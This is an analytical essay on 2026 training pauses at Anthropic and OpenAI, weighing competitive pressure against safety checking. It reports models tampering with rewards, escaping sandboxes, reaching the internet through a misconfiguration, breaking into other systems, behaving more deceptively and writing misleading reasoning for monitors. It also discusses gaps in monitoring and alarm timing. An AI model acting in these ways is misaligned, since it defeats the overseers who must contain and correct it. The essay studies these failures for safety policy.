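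Anthropic had been producing training environments faster than it could check them, so in April, before these incidents, it froze all changes for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including tasks on which a model could cheat.

To find out how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its enclosure, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Several of the company's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations, although models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. The experiment suggests that the April work removed a real cause of danger, and so reduced risk faster than another month of routine testing probably would have. But Anthropic says that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct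 warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in use.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, the day after it described its pauses. The British institute AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, although comparable American organisations did, according to a Financial Times report cited in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By September 11, while Altman was considering a joint pause with rivals, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that the two companies are competing to look the most careful without slowing so much that they lose customers.

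Neither company's summer pause could easily have led a rival to pause in response. OpenAI's announcement described its two-week pause in the past tense, and Anthropic had restarted most of its training before telling anyone about its pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that stops first loses much of the benefit if its rivals learn of it late. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the pauses a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

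### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused training again on September 20, after a research model used a misconfiguration to get limited internet access. This time the public heard about the pause while it was still in force. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It set no minimum length for the pause and didn't say that anyone outside the company would have to agree to the restart.

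KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training resumed on October 1 without internet access. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new defences. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the models found, among other things, escapes from strengthened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways of communicating between supposedly isolated tasks. On October 22, METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, announced that they had found several more vulnerabilities. If any of these were still open on October 1, OpenAI had restarted training before it knew how well its defences worked. Waiting for the October 22 announcement would have made the pause almost three times as long.

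During the pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

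Here a bad test result clearly stopped a release. The delay seems to have done OpenAI little harm. By November 17, the research group Epoch AI had compared the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's newest public model in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found them roughly level. OpenAI could also sell the original GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, whereas a company whose only product failed its tests would find it harder to wait.

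OpenAI has since tried to make its decisions less improvised. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day it shelved the model, OpenAI argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are complete, evidence-based arguments about risk like those for aircraft or nuclear reactors. The company calls this an aspiration and admits that rigorous arguments are harder to make about AI, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

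In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. The company can also halt a model within 35 seconds of deciding to, using a system described in its *Control Room*. Before that decision, under the August procedure, OpenAI aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to determine whether the alarm was false. A model could therefore have about an hour to act before the 35 seconds began.

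### Weeks and years

These cases show that a leading company can stop for days or weeks with rivals close behind. They are much weaker evidence about longer pauses, because the risk that a rival launches first grows with the length of the pause. If the rival hazard is 2% a month, the rival has a 0.7% chance of launching first during an 11-day pause. That chance rises to 45% over two and a half years, the best wait in the main example of when to stop checking.

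Short pauses also remove less risk. If ordinary checking removes 10% of the remaining risk each month, 11 days of it removes about 4%. The companies probably gained more than this, because they were fixing specific faults that had just become obvious. After those are fixed, further work is likely to go more slowly, and a company then has to keep giving up progress for improvements that outsiders can't see.

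The longer pauses were narrower. In April, Anthropic paused changes to training environments for a month, and during its summer pause it continued lower-risk training. OpenAI's September pause covered more but lasted only 11 days. Nobody has yet stopped all work on stronger models for even a few months while a competitor continued.

The summer and September pauses followed incidents in which a model had accessed systems it was not supposed to. A developer that pauses only after an incident is relying on the first serious one being survivable. The April freeze is more encouraging because Anthropic acted on signs of trouble in its training process before it knew of any break-ins by its models.

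### What the present evidence supports

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed, as a best guess, with Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. It agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

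This kind of risk can be low for one model and much higher for the next. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and a 1% chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it is. The residual risk is then 0.2%. If the next model is just as likely to be misaligned but would have a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 5%. A safe launch of the first model would therefore be almost no evidence that the second is safe to launch.

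METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A rival or a government that relied on the public report would have been too optimistic. This makes a rival's safety, q, harder to estimate even when the rival publishes a good deal, and is a reason to give outside reviewers more access. Altman promised in September that OpenAI would have embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. The company signed agreements with four independent assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of the promise.

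For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

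This evidence is hard to weigh because the sources are anonymous and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Without the test results, outsiders can't turn the sources' doubts into an estimate of r. But the sources have seen evidence that the public hasn't, and people usually have more reason to overrate their own company's work than to call it dangerous. Their doubts suggest that the companies' residual risk may have risen over the year despite the new checks, because the models improved faster than the checks did.

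### When internal use becomes a launch

Mills reports that employees at both companies are debating whether to keep the strongest models inside the company. This would keep the models away from criminals and reduce the number of copies running. But an Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, and a model that staff use to write code or run experiments may have broad access.

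An internal model is also the kind most likely to help build its successor, and it could pass on a hidden flaw even if no customer uses either model. For a self-modifying AI, the dangerous step may therefore come when staff first let it work on the company's own research, perhaps months before any announcement.

Companies have spent little time checking models before using them internally. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it allowed wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April and withheld from the public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. OpenAI similarly paused a model because of behaviour that its earlier tests had missed, then returned it to internal use in July,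 according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*.

Running more copies doesn't fully solve this problem. A thousand copies running for a day provide a thousand days of experience, but none has worked for longer than a day. If a model starts to misbehave only after a week on one task, or after it has built up access to many systems, a 24-hour review will miss it. Staged access helps because a team can give a model a little more freedom at a time and watch what it does, as long as the team can still take that freedom back.

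Rules written around public release are a poor fit for this problem. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers released models, but it covers models used internally only "in some cases", for the risk that they get around human oversight. The three stages OpenAI described in November are an improvement, since a model now needs a review before staff can use it. But competition is likely to put the most pressure on that review, because using a stronger model internally speeds up a company's research at once, and rivals who can't see when that use starts may assume it already has.
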